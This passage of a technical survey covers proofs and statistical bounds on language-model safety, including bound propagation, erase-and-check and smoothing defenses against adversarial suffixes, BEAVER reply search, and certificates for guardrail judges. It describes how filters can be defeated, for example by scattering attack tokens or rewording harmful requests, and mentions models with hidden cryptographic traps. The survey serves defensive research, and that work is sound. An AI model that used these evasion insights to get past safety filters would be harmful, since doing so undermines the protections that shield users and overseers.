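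A critic in the same discussion argues that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, with no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true." For example, an arbitrary program may happen to stop after exactly 100 steps. The reply is that there are so many programs that some are bound to do this, whereas P(C) is so unlikely that we shouldn't expect it to hold by chance even among the many possible circuits. I find this convincing as an argument that P(C) wouldn't hold by luck, but less convincing as an argument that its explanation must be shorter than an exhaustive check.

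Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to one of its proponents. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a response from March 2025, shows that under an additional assumption, V could reject a share of the circuits without the property that is arbitrarily close to 100%, though its running time might grow exponentially as the share of mistakes shrinks. The response's author leans toward thinking the conjecture is false, partly because this stronger version is harder to believe. One of the proponents answered that the stronger version also seems plausible.

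The conjecture seems to have no proof or refutation so far, and it may stay open for a long time. If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would prove that P and NP differ. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because those axioms can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

### Finding the explanation

Even if a short explanation exists, it may be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that analyzing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

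In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC turned this into a more specific goal. The explanation should be at most proportional in length to the network's weights, and finding it should take at most about as much computation as training. An algorithm given the explanation should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This goal is weaker than a proof because the estimate may rest on unproved assumptions, such as the independence of errors.

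ARC has made progress on random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling, but a random network has no learned structure to explain. For structured networks, the ARC researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag." *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out, and that nobody knows how to decide which parts of a network to include.

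### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers could aim for networks that have short proofs instead of trying to verify whatever network ordinary training produces. These networks might be less capable.

The simplest way to get a network with a strong proven guarantee is to train several and keep one that passes. For the group operations studied by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, a developer would need about 2.2 training runs on average to get a network with a proven accuracy of at least 95%, with essentially no loss of actual accuracy. Lee and colleagues' sorting task, however, yielded only one fully correct network in about 30 runs. Training a large language model 30 times would be extremely expensive, and there is no known proof method to apply to the results.

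Developers could also restrict the architecture. Feng and Stiller's fast method requires a single attention head, but a language model limited to one head would probably be much less capable. The readable transformer programs are also restricted, and the one Lee and colleagues used as a baseline for addition got nearly all complete answers wrong. Some of that failure may come from the training method rather than the restrictions.

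A less drastic option is to reward verifiability during training. The crosscoder penalty did this but raised reconstruction error by 20%. The added error is in the network that describes the language model, not in the language model itself. Ladner and Althoff likewise retrained only an interpretable replacement for one layer.

Training could reduce compounding error more directly by limiting how much each layer magnifies differences. In the twelve-layer example, lowering the factor from 2 to 1.1 would cut the final bound from about 41 to 0.21. But a language model sometimes has to react strongly to a small change, such as the word "not" in an instruction, and a strict limit could make such distinctions harder to learn.

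*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that no efficient modification that preserves a model's capabilities can make verification easy in every case. It considers a model with a hidden trap, built from a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the trap survives the modification, a verifier still has to find it. This worst-case argument concerns a deliberately constructed model, and it doesn't rule out training a verifiable model from the start or accepting some loss of capability. It is not yet known how large that loss would be for a useful language model, because the measurements so far come from toy networks and from replacements for parts of larger ones.

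## Guarantees over restricted sets of prompts

A guarantee can cover every prompt in a specified set without covering every possible prompt. If a developer proves that a property holds for the whole set, an attacker can't break it with any prompt from that set. The hard part is finding a set that is simple enough to make the proof feasible but still contains the prompts an attacker would use.

### Pushing a region through the network

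Bound propagation runs a network on a whole region of inputs at once. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The verifier encloses the inputs in a simple shape. For each layer in turn, it computes a new shape that contains everything the layer could output. If the last shape contains no forbidden outputs, then no input in the region can produce one.

The simplest shape is a box, with one interval for each number. Bollig's network computes the larger of two numbers as max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0). If x₁ lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and x₂ between 1.9 and 2.1, the first term lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the second lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the third is 0. Adding these intervals puts the output between 2.7 and 3.3, although its true range is 2.9 to 3.1. If the specification requires an output of at least 2.8, the network meets it, but the calculation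 can't show this. Exact verification is NP-hard, so the leading verifiers trade exactness for speed and can raise such false alarms, as Ladner and Althoff note.

The box is too wide because it is computed as if the two terms varied independently, when both contain x₂. A zonotope, a shape defined by a center and a list of directions, can represent this dependence. We can write x₁ = 3 + 0.1a and x₂ = 2 + 0.1b, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. The first term is then 1 + 0.1a − 0.1b and the second is 2 + 0.1b. The b terms cancel in the sum, leaving 3 + 0.1a, so the range is exact.

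Cancellation works less well when a term like max(d, 0) can equal either d or 0 within the input range. Suppose both inputs range from 2.9 to 3.1, so the difference d = x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. The verifier replaces max(d, 0) with 0.5d + 0.1, a straight line that never lies below it. This gives an upper bound on the output of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1, which reaches 3.2, while the true maximum is 3.1. Such gaps compound from layer to layer.

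### Bounds for attention

Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers, which bounds each product by a plane. If q lies between 1 and 3 and k between 2 and 4, then (q − 1)(4 − k) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

qk ≤ 4q + k − 4.

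This plane is exact when q is 1, but at q = 3 and k = 2 it gives 10 when the product is 6. A second plane, 2q + 3k − 6, is exact when q is 3 but gives 8 instead of 4 at q = 1 and k = 4.

Using whichever plane is lower at each point would give a tighter bound, but the number of planes to track would grow exponentially through the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take a weighted average of the two planes, which is also a valid bound, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or they give up. They tested this on ten models with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, allowing the embedding of one word to vary. The improvement over the 2020 method was small for one-layer models, but for six layers they could certify a region with up to 3.6 times the radius.

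*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a more elaborate zonotope that represents products directly and includes the constraint that attention weights add up to one. In the second layer of BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, it certified that a head would keep attending most to the same token in 92.5% of cases, compared with 51.2% for linear bounds and 3.8% for plain intervals. Attacks failed to change the top token in 95% of cases, so a better method could have certified at most about 2.5 percentage points more.

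### What a ball around an embedding contains

These certificates usually cover a ball, meaning every vector within some distance of the original embeddings. A ball contains infinitely many vectors, but a typed prompt can only use token embeddings, and BERT-tiny has 30,522 of them. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the two closest are 0.030 apart, measured by the coordinate that differs most, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. The certificates for BERT-tiny's final output use radii of at most 0.002. Each ball therefore contains only one real prompt, the one at its center, and one forward pass would have been enough to check it.

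The certificates matter if an attacker can feed vectors directly into the model, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* presents them as protection against that kind of attack and does not address word swaps.

A larger ball would include more prompts, but not necessarily the right ones. Nearby embeddings can belong to words with different meanings, and a rephrased request can be far from the original. Agarwal and colleagues raise a similar objection to training networks with a limit on how much their outputs can change when their inputs change. The limit applies to distances between embeddings, but the developer cares about strings.

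A verifier can also build the region from real words. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) starts with each word's eight nearest neighbors in an embedding space adjusted to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. It then drops any substitute that would make the sentence much less probable according to a language model. If all eight remained for every word of a 20-word sentence, there would be 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions of the sentence. A region that encloses each word's substitutes covers all these versions in one calculation, but it also includes points between the words' embeddings, which loosens the bound.

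This set makes sense for a review classifier, which should give all these versions the same label. It is less useful for a chatbot, because an attacker has no reason to stick to synonyms.

### The largest model so far

The largest complete transformer analyzed with bound propagation seems to be the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether the most likely next token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings can shift by up to a given radius. It certified 98% of 50 prompts at a radius of 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, taking about 22 seconds per prompt. At the largest radius, attacks failed to change the prediction for 90% of the prompts, so many of the uncertified ones are probably stable too.

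However, these certificates are not strict proofs, because they need a limit on how far the model's final vector can move, and the method only estimates that limit by trying 20 random shifts and doubling the result. An earlier version multiplied by 1.5 and certified two cases that a targeted attack then broke. With the larger factor, the same attacks contradicted no certificate, but the factor had been chosen to achieve that.

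A strict formula exists, but it gives much larger limits than sampling does. On a toy network with four layers, the strict limit was at least 75 times the sampled one. In one case, when no input moved by more than 0.005, the strict limit on an internal value's movement was 125, while the sampled estimate was 0.06.

The same method has certified only the attention in a single layer of the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It succeeded in 41.1% of cases at a radius of 0.0005 and took about 45 minutes per prompt.

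### Erasing what an attacker added

Many attacks on chatbots leave the harmful request intact and add text to it, often gibberish found by an automated search. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defense against such additions, which it calls erase-and-check. The defense needs a safety filter, a separate program that labels a prompt harmful or safe.

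Suppose the filter recognizes an 80-token request P as harmful, and an attacker appends a 20-token suffix α. Erase-and-check runs the filter on all 100 tokens, then on the first 99, the first 98 and so on, until it has erased a chosen maximum of d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt. With d = 20, the last version is P itself, which the filter flags, so the system rejects P + α whatever the suffix is.

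With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but 21 runs of the filter are enough to handle any of them. This doesn't conflict with the proof that a black-box verifier must query every input. The filter itself can be a black box, but the erasing procedure makes the answer for P + α depend on the answer for P, so no single suffix can be an exception.

Additions elsewhere in the prompt require more checks, because the defender doesn't know where to erase. The table assumes the defender receives a 100-token prompt, including 20 tokens the attacker added.

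| Where the tokens go | Checks grow as | Checks needed | Altered prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| In one block anywhere | nd | 1,811 | 8 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | 7 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹²⁰ |

For k separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd)ᵏ, so two blocks of up to 20 tokens each require over a million. Using a small filter based on the language model DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues checked a prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens in 0.30 seconds. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. The researchers knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, but an attacker who learned that a system covers only single blocks would have a reason to develop one.

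Checking a random sample of the shortened prompts is faster but gives up the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues checked 30% of them and still caught more than 90% of the suffix attacks they tried.

### The guarantee is only as good as the filter

Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee as an inequality. For harmful prompts P from any fixed source, and every suffix α of at most d tokens,

Pr[erase-and-check flags P + α] ≥ Pr[filter flags P].

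One can therefore measure the certified detection rate without running any attack, by trying the filter on ordinary harmful prompts. A filter made by prompting the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from a public dataset, and there is no guarantee for the other 8%. The DistilBERT filter, which Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence, even for requests of the same kind.

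Reworded requests are a bigger problem. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter without the erasing procedure, adding 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. Erase-and-check defeats those attacks, but they show how easily the filter's output changes. An attacker could instead reword the request until the filter no longer detects it. The guarantee doesn't apply in that case, because erasing tokens can't restore the words the attacker replaced.

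The inequality also puts no limit on false alarms, so a filter that flagged everything would satisfy it. Shortening a harmless prompt can make it look harmful, as when "How do I kill a process in Linux?" loses its last few words. To reduce this problem, Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. In the suffix version, the system labeled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When the added block could be anywhere, the system had to make more checks, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Llama 2's accuracy then fell so quickly that the researchers stopped at 12 erased tokens.

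### Voting over random deletions

Randomized smoothing, a technique best known from image recognition, avoids the exhaustive search. In one version for text, the defender makes many copies of the prompt, deletes each token in each copy with probability r, runs the filter on all the copies and takes a majority vote.

Suppose an attacker has inserted m tokens. A copy loses all of them with probability rᵐ, and what is left then has the same distribution as a random copy of the original prompt. If the filter flags a share s of the original's random copies, it must flag at least a share rᵐs of the altered prompt's copies. The vote is therefore certain to come out right, apart from sampling error, if

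rᵐs > ½.

The amount of computation depends on the number of copies, perhaps a thousand, and not on where the attacker put the tokens. But the condition is hard to meet. For m = 20, even a filter with s = 1 needs r above 0.966, which leaves fewer than three tokens of an 80-token request on average. Hardly any filter could recognize a harmful request from three random tokens. The defender also has to estimate the shares from samples, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

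Kumar and colleagues report much better certified results for erase-and-check than for smoothing. Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one version of it is flagged, while smoothing requires a majority. They can use this rule because they guard only against harmful prompts being made to look safe. They argue that users gain nothing by making their own safe prompts look harmful. That assumption is reasonable for someone typing into a chatbot, but less so for an assistant that reads emails or web pages, where a third party could add a harmful-looking sentence to make the assistant refuse to work.

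### Prompts that fit a pattern

A short description can cover infinitely many prompts, for example all those that consist of "Translate into French:" followed by a string of lowercase letters. A finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed number of states, can check whether a prompt fits this pattern.

A pattern can match too many prompts to check one by one. For example, there are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, strings of 20 lowercase letters. But if the model, like the pattern, is a machine with finitely many states, a verifier can run the two side by side and record which pairs of states they can reach together. If the pattern has 10 states and the model 1,000, there are at most 10,000 pairs. With 100,000 tokens to try from each pair, the verifier can check strings of every length in at most a billion steps. The certificate for the gene-finding network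 was short for the same reason.

A transformer has no built-in short list of states, so Agarwal and colleagues try to extract one from a table of the network's outputs for every pairing of a prefix and a suffix of up to θ tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, their algorithm fills another table with that token inserted between prefix and suffix. If the first table has low rank, a small weighted automaton can reproduce it.

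The size of these tables again depends on the number of possible prompts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and θ = 1, the algorithm must run the network about 10¹⁵ times, which is the number of possible three-token prompts. The theorem about the automaton's accuracy then covers prompts of at most θ tokens, in this case one, and the network has already run on all of these. For longer prompts, the theorem only limits the total error, assuming that such prompts are rare. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential amount of computation has kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

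### Programs built for a model checker

Another approach starts from programs that software can already verify. C-RASP is a small programming language whose main operation counts the earlier positions in a string that satisfy some condition. Theorists designed it to capture what transformers can compute. To recognize balanced brackets, for example, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts the string if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

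*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and passes the result to an existing model checker. The checker tries to prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, or that one accepts only strings the other accepts. A successful proof covers strings of every length. If the claim is false, the checker can return a string that refutes it. No algorithm can settle every such question about C-RASP, so some runs may never finish.

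In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues searched for smaller programs equivalent to a given one. A random search proposed candidates, and each string that refuted a candidate was added to the search's examples. For balanced brackets, learning from 1,000 examples alone had produced a program that was right on 99.5% of test strings. With the checker, the search took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds to find a program provably right on all strings. It succeeded for 15 of 18 benchmark languages within 300 seconds. When they gave the search labeled examples and only a partial specification, it succeeded for 11 of the 18.

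These proofs are about the programs, which Jiang and colleagues learned directly from examples without training a transformer. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for a class of idealized networks. C-RASP is conjectured to describe exactly the languages that transformers can learn from short strings and then recognize at any length, but even if this is true, a particular trained network may deviate from its program on some inputs. To extend the guarantee to the network, someone would have to prove that it agrees with the program on every string, which is again a claim about a transformer's behavior on every input.

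## Bounds on the probability of a bad output

Developers who can't prove that a language model never fails can still try to bound how often it fails. They usually sample prompts, check the replies and calculate a statistical bound. For a single prompt, a program can also search the possible replies and bound the probability of a bad one without random sampling.

### What a clean test record is worth

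Suppose a model fails on a share p of its queries. The probability that n independent test queries all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a clean record rules out p at 95% confidence. The upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard statistical tool from 1934. An upper limit of one in a million requires n to be about 3 million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit, which raises the required n to about 3.7 million. With the one-sided version, a single failure during testing raises the required n to about 4.7 million.

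At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion queries a day still fails a thousand times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three billion samples with no failures.

The 95% means that a model that fails more often than one time in a million would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a model that passed fails less often than that. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases whichever one passes, the 95% no longer applies.

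The bound also assumes that the test queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the queries the model will later receive. Even then, it limits only the average failure rate. An average of one in a million could mean that the model fails one time in a million on every prompt, or that it fails every time on a prompt that makes up a millionth of the traffic.

### Writing the prompt distribution as a program

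Testers often leave the input distribution vague. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small programming language for defining it exactly. A Lumos program draws random items from a graph, inserts them into a template and sends the result to the model. In one example, the items are questions that might elicit harmful replies, and questions with similar meanings are linked. The program picks three linked questions and asks them in one conversation. The run counts as a success only if a separate judge labels all three replies safe. After a set number of runs, Lumos calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of success. The interval requires independent runs, so the judge must start a fresh session each time and no tool may reuse stored answers.

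Chaudhary and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images of simulated road scenes. They sampled 200 scenes for each combination of task and weather. One task asked whether a right turn was possible when the road was clear. On this task, the 95% interval for Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was 78% to 88% in good weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. In one rainy scene, the model advised against the turn because of poor visibility. A certificate from the good-weather scenes would have been correct for those scenes but would have greatly overstated the model's accuracy in heavy rain.

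Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are the strongest attainable for deployed systems, because isolated failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs. This is roughly right for a tester who can only prompt a model and read its replies. It is too strong as a general claim, because erase-and-check covers every suffix up to a chosen length without sampling them.

### Searching the replies to one prompt

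A tester who can see the model's next-token probabilities can do better than counting failures. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies to one prompt. Each branch is a sequence of tokens, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished sequence and runs one forward pass to get the probability of each possible next token. When a reply is complete, the oracle checks whether it meets the specification.

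A toy model has three tokens: a, b and an end-of-response token. At every step it picks a with probability 0.3, b with probability 0.1, and the end-of-response token with probability 0.6. The specification allows any reply that does not end in b, including an empty one.

| Forward pass | Sequence extended | Reply completed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet (1) | empty (0.6), good | 0.600 | 1.000 |
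| 2 | a (0.3) | a (0.18), good | 0.780 | 1.000 |
| 3 | b (0.1) | b (0.06), bad | 0.780 | 0.940 |
| 4 | aa (0.09) | aa (0.054), good | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| 5 | ab (0.03) | ab (0.018), bad | 0.834 | 0.922 |
| 6 | ba (0.03) | ba (0.018), good | 0.852 | 0.922 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the good replies found so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total for the bad ones. The gap between them is the probability of the unfinished replies, which could still turn out good or bad. The true probability of a good reply in this example is 0.9, because 40% of replies contain at least one letter and a quarter of those end in b.

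Both bounds are valid after every pass, so the search can stop at any time. After four passes, they prove that the toy model meets a requirement of 80% good replies and fails one of 95%, but they don't yet settle a requirement of 90%.

Later tokens can't undo some violations. If the specification were that the reply must not contain b, BEAVER could count the whole b branch as bad after the first pass, without extending it. Wadhwa and colleagues use this shortcut for toxic language and insecure code.

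### Why the search can be short

BEAVER stops when every unsettled sequence has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses. For replies of up to N tokens, this takes fewer than N/ε forward passes. A reply can begin with only one unfinished sequence of a given length, so the probabilities of all the unfinished sequences of that length add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. There are N possible lengths, from 0 to N − 1, so BEAVER extends fewer than N/ε sequences, using one forward pass for each.

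This limit doesn't depend on vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁶⁵ sequences of 32 tokens, but for ε = 0.001 the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier that extends one sequence per forward pass can reach the same tolerance with fewer passes.

However, the limit is on the number of passes, not the gap between the bounds. If a model chose its first token evenly from 10,000 options, each would have a probability of 0.0001. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER would stop after one pass with bounds of 0 and 1, which rule out nothing. The method works best when a few replies account for most of the probability.

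### What BEAVER could and couldn't settle

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary request from a benchmark with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. For privacy, a reply was bad if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from a public archive of the company Enron's emails. For code, a reply was bad if a set of rules for detecting insecure C and C++ flagged it, and for toxicity, if a learned classifier did.

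A prompt counts as risky for a model if the model gives a bad reply more than 10% of the time, and safe otherwise. Each row of the table adds up the verdicts for all five models, so it covers 1,500 model-prompt pairs.

| Task | Longest reply | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided | Proved risky by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 769 |
| Secure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 485 |
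| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | about 127 |

BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as the sampling method, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. But that sampling method is unusual in that it draws whole replies and counts only the exact probability of each distinct reply, so it makes little progress when a model can phrase a toxic reply in thousands of ways. BEAVER can account for all the continuations of a toxic opening at once.

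An ordinary statistical test would have done much better than this baseline. Gemma-3-12B gave toxic replies at least 68% of the time on average. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for about 78 full-length replies, and a prompt with that rate would produce around 53 toxic ones. From those counts, a Clopper-Pearson interval would put the rate far above 10% at any usual confidence level. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds don't depend on luck in sampling.

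The "safe" verdict is also weak. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a bad reply, someone who sends it 29 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. A stricter threshold would require a much smaller gap between the bounds. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the average gap was 0.393 at ε = 0.01, 0.247 at 0.001 and 0.153 at 0.0001, and each reduction in ε took about five times as many forward passes as the previous setting. If that trend continued, shrinking the gap to one in a million would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as many passes as ε = 0.0001 did.

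The results depend on how the software picks tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues mostly analyzed temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. With settings that favor likely tokens, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9. When the software always picked the most likely token, none remained undecided. Each setting needs its own certificate, and results can differ widely between settings. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER inside Lumos to bound how often Qwen3-4B keeps email addresses private under adversarial prompts. The lower and upper bounds averaged 52% and 76%. When they drew one reply per prompt at the default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%.

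Two runs with identical settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because rounding slightly changed the computed probabilities. Strictly speaking, each set of bounds is valid only for the probabilities computed in that run.

The longest replies in these tests were only 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, and verifying one took around two minutes. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains per prompt and used BEAVER only on the answers. The guarantee for each answer is therefore conditional on its chain, and any claim about the chains in general is statistical. Of 164 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking whose draft code passed the security rules, 80 still led to answers that BEAVER proved risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

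### From single prompts to a distribution

The 300 prompts for each task were random draws from a larger collection, so Wadhwa and colleagues could also calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of risky prompts. On privacy, at least 42% of the collection was risky for each model, at 95% confidence. On secure code, the lower limits ranged from 27% to 46%, and on toxicity from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the true shares may be higher, even above the intervals' upper limits.

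The collections are small enough that sampling was hardly necessary. At the reported speed, BEAVER could process all 10,000 prompts in the privacy collection in a little over an hour per model. The code and toxicity collections would take about five or six hours each. The results would cover every prompt in a collection and need no confidence level, although some prompts would remain undecided. If "safe" means at most a 10% chance of a leak, any model found safe on all 10,000 privacy prompts would have a small universal guarantee.

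### Proving danger without being able to prove safety

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for very improbable harmful replies. Their method averages the model's internal vectors over 64 harmful replies to a prompt and over 64 harmless ones, then takes the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harm. The search favors branches that are both probable and aligned with that direction. The method adds the probability of each branch the oracle flags to a running total.

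That total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the direction is meaningless. A poor direction makes the search miss harmful replies, which lowers the total but can't push it above the true value.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a list of three forbidden phrases as the oracle. After generating about 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling had found no harmful reply and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004%. This showed that the model could produce a forbidden phrase, but the two limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from about once in 20 attempts to once in two million.

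Nazeri and colleagues' method gives no upper bound on the probability of harm, so it can never certify that a prompt is safe. If it finds no harmful replies, the model may be harmless or the search may have looked in the wrong places. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and tested it with the same budget as BEAVER, using two models and 50 prompts per task. It proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did in all four comparisons. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it found 20 and BEAVER found 47. But these comparisons used the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events. BEAVER examines likely replies first, so it could take a very long time to reach a reply with a probability of one in a trillion.

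Even rare harmful replies matter when a model answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a model that seems safe can still produce such replies at the scale of a deployed service, though the paper's method gives estimates without guarantees.

### Certificates for filters and guarded systems

Many services use a second model, often called a judge or guardrail, to block harmful replies. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound how often such a judge makes mistakes. PAC-Bayes bounds compare what a model has learned with a preference fixed before training, which in this case is for changes with a short description. If training changed the judge in a way that takes only L bits to write down, the judge can't have memorized many of its n training examples. A simple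 version of the bound states that, with 95% confidence,

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

The smallest update that Lamb and colleagues describe for Llama Guard 3, a judge with 8 billion parameters, takes 80 bits. For that update, the square-root term adds about one percentage point to the bound with their largest dataset (300,567 examples) and 19 points with their smallest (792 examples). A standard fine-tuning method needed at least 800,000 bits on the largest dataset, which would add about 96 points and make the bound nearly vacuous.

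Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula and get useful bounds on all four of their datasets. On the largest, they guarantee error rates of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. Restricting the updates raises measured error by 2 to 7 percentage points compared with standard fine-tuning. Clopper-Pearson could also certify a judge, but it needs labeled examples kept out of training, which can be scarce.

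Conformal methods use a separate calibration sample to set limits on errors, with few assumptions about the model. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply this idea to a system that checks its reply piece by piece and rewrites any piece that a guardrail flags. They calculate an upper bound on the system's average risk. In tests on harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, the risk stayed below the chosen limit of 10% in every configuration. However, the risk score comes from the same guardrail, so a harmful reply that the guardrail fails to recognize passes the check and also counts as safe when the bound is calculated.

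Both kinds of certificate apply only while conditions stay the same. Lamb and colleagues note that the guarantee would no longer cover the judge if there were a change in the model that writes the replies, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts.

### Outputs come with probabilities, prompts don't

The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, as does the number of possible prompts. BEAVER can still leave nearly all replies unexamined because the model assigns them almost no probability. Even if all of them were bad, they would add no more to the probability of a bad output than the gap between the bounds.

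Nothing comparable limits the effect of unexamined prompts. Let f(x) be the probability of a bad reply to prompt x, and let D(x) be the share of the traffic that consists of x. The average failure rate is

Σ D(x) f(x),

and a prompt with a tiny D(x) hardly affects it. An attacker looks for the prompt with the highest f(x), and D doesn't matter for that search. Typing an improbable prompt is as easy as typing a common one.

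One can also assign probabilities to prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* does this with a separate model, which makes the distribution explicit and reproducible. But these probabilities describe what that model would write, and an attacker need not follow any assumed distribution of prompts. By contrast, when BEAVER assigns a reply a probability of one in a billion, the tested model will produce that reply about that often, provided the software samples as specified.

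### Could a broad enough distribution cover attacks?

A tester might respond by sampling from a distribution that includes every kind of attack. If no prompt is more than c times as common among the attacker's prompts as in the test distribution, the model's failure rate on the attacker's prompts is at most c times its rate on the test distribution. For example, if testing limits the latter rate to one in a million and c is 1,000, the attacker succeeds at most 0.1% of the time.

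But c becomes enormous when an attacker can pick a single prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. A uniform test distribution gives each a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so c is 10¹⁰⁰ for an attacker who always sends the same one. Any useful limit would then take more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ clean samples, which is more than running every prompt once would take.

Concentrating the input distribution on plausible text helps only to a limited extent. If each token of a fluent prompt has a probability of about one in 20 given the tokens before it, a particular 20-token prompt still has a probability of only about 10⁻²⁶. Gibberish suffixes would be far less probable, so a more realistic distribution gives weaker protection against them.

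The better argument for broad distributions is that attacks come in families. If most variants of a jailbreak work, a tester needs to sample only a few to discover the problem. BEAVER's results support this to some extent, since large shares of the adversarial collections were risky and 300 prompts were enough to show it. But failures can also be isolated, as many of the leaks in Feng and Stiller's experiments were.

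A distribution also can't include families of prompts that its designers haven't thought of. BEAVER's privacy collection uses a single persona and 20 additional instructions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a different persona. Even rewording familiar requests can make a classifier much less accurate. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a safety classifier trained on ordinary prompts was 79% accurate on such prompts and 59% accurate on adversarial rewrites. The paper's conformal method still met its guarantee on the rewrites, but less efficiently.

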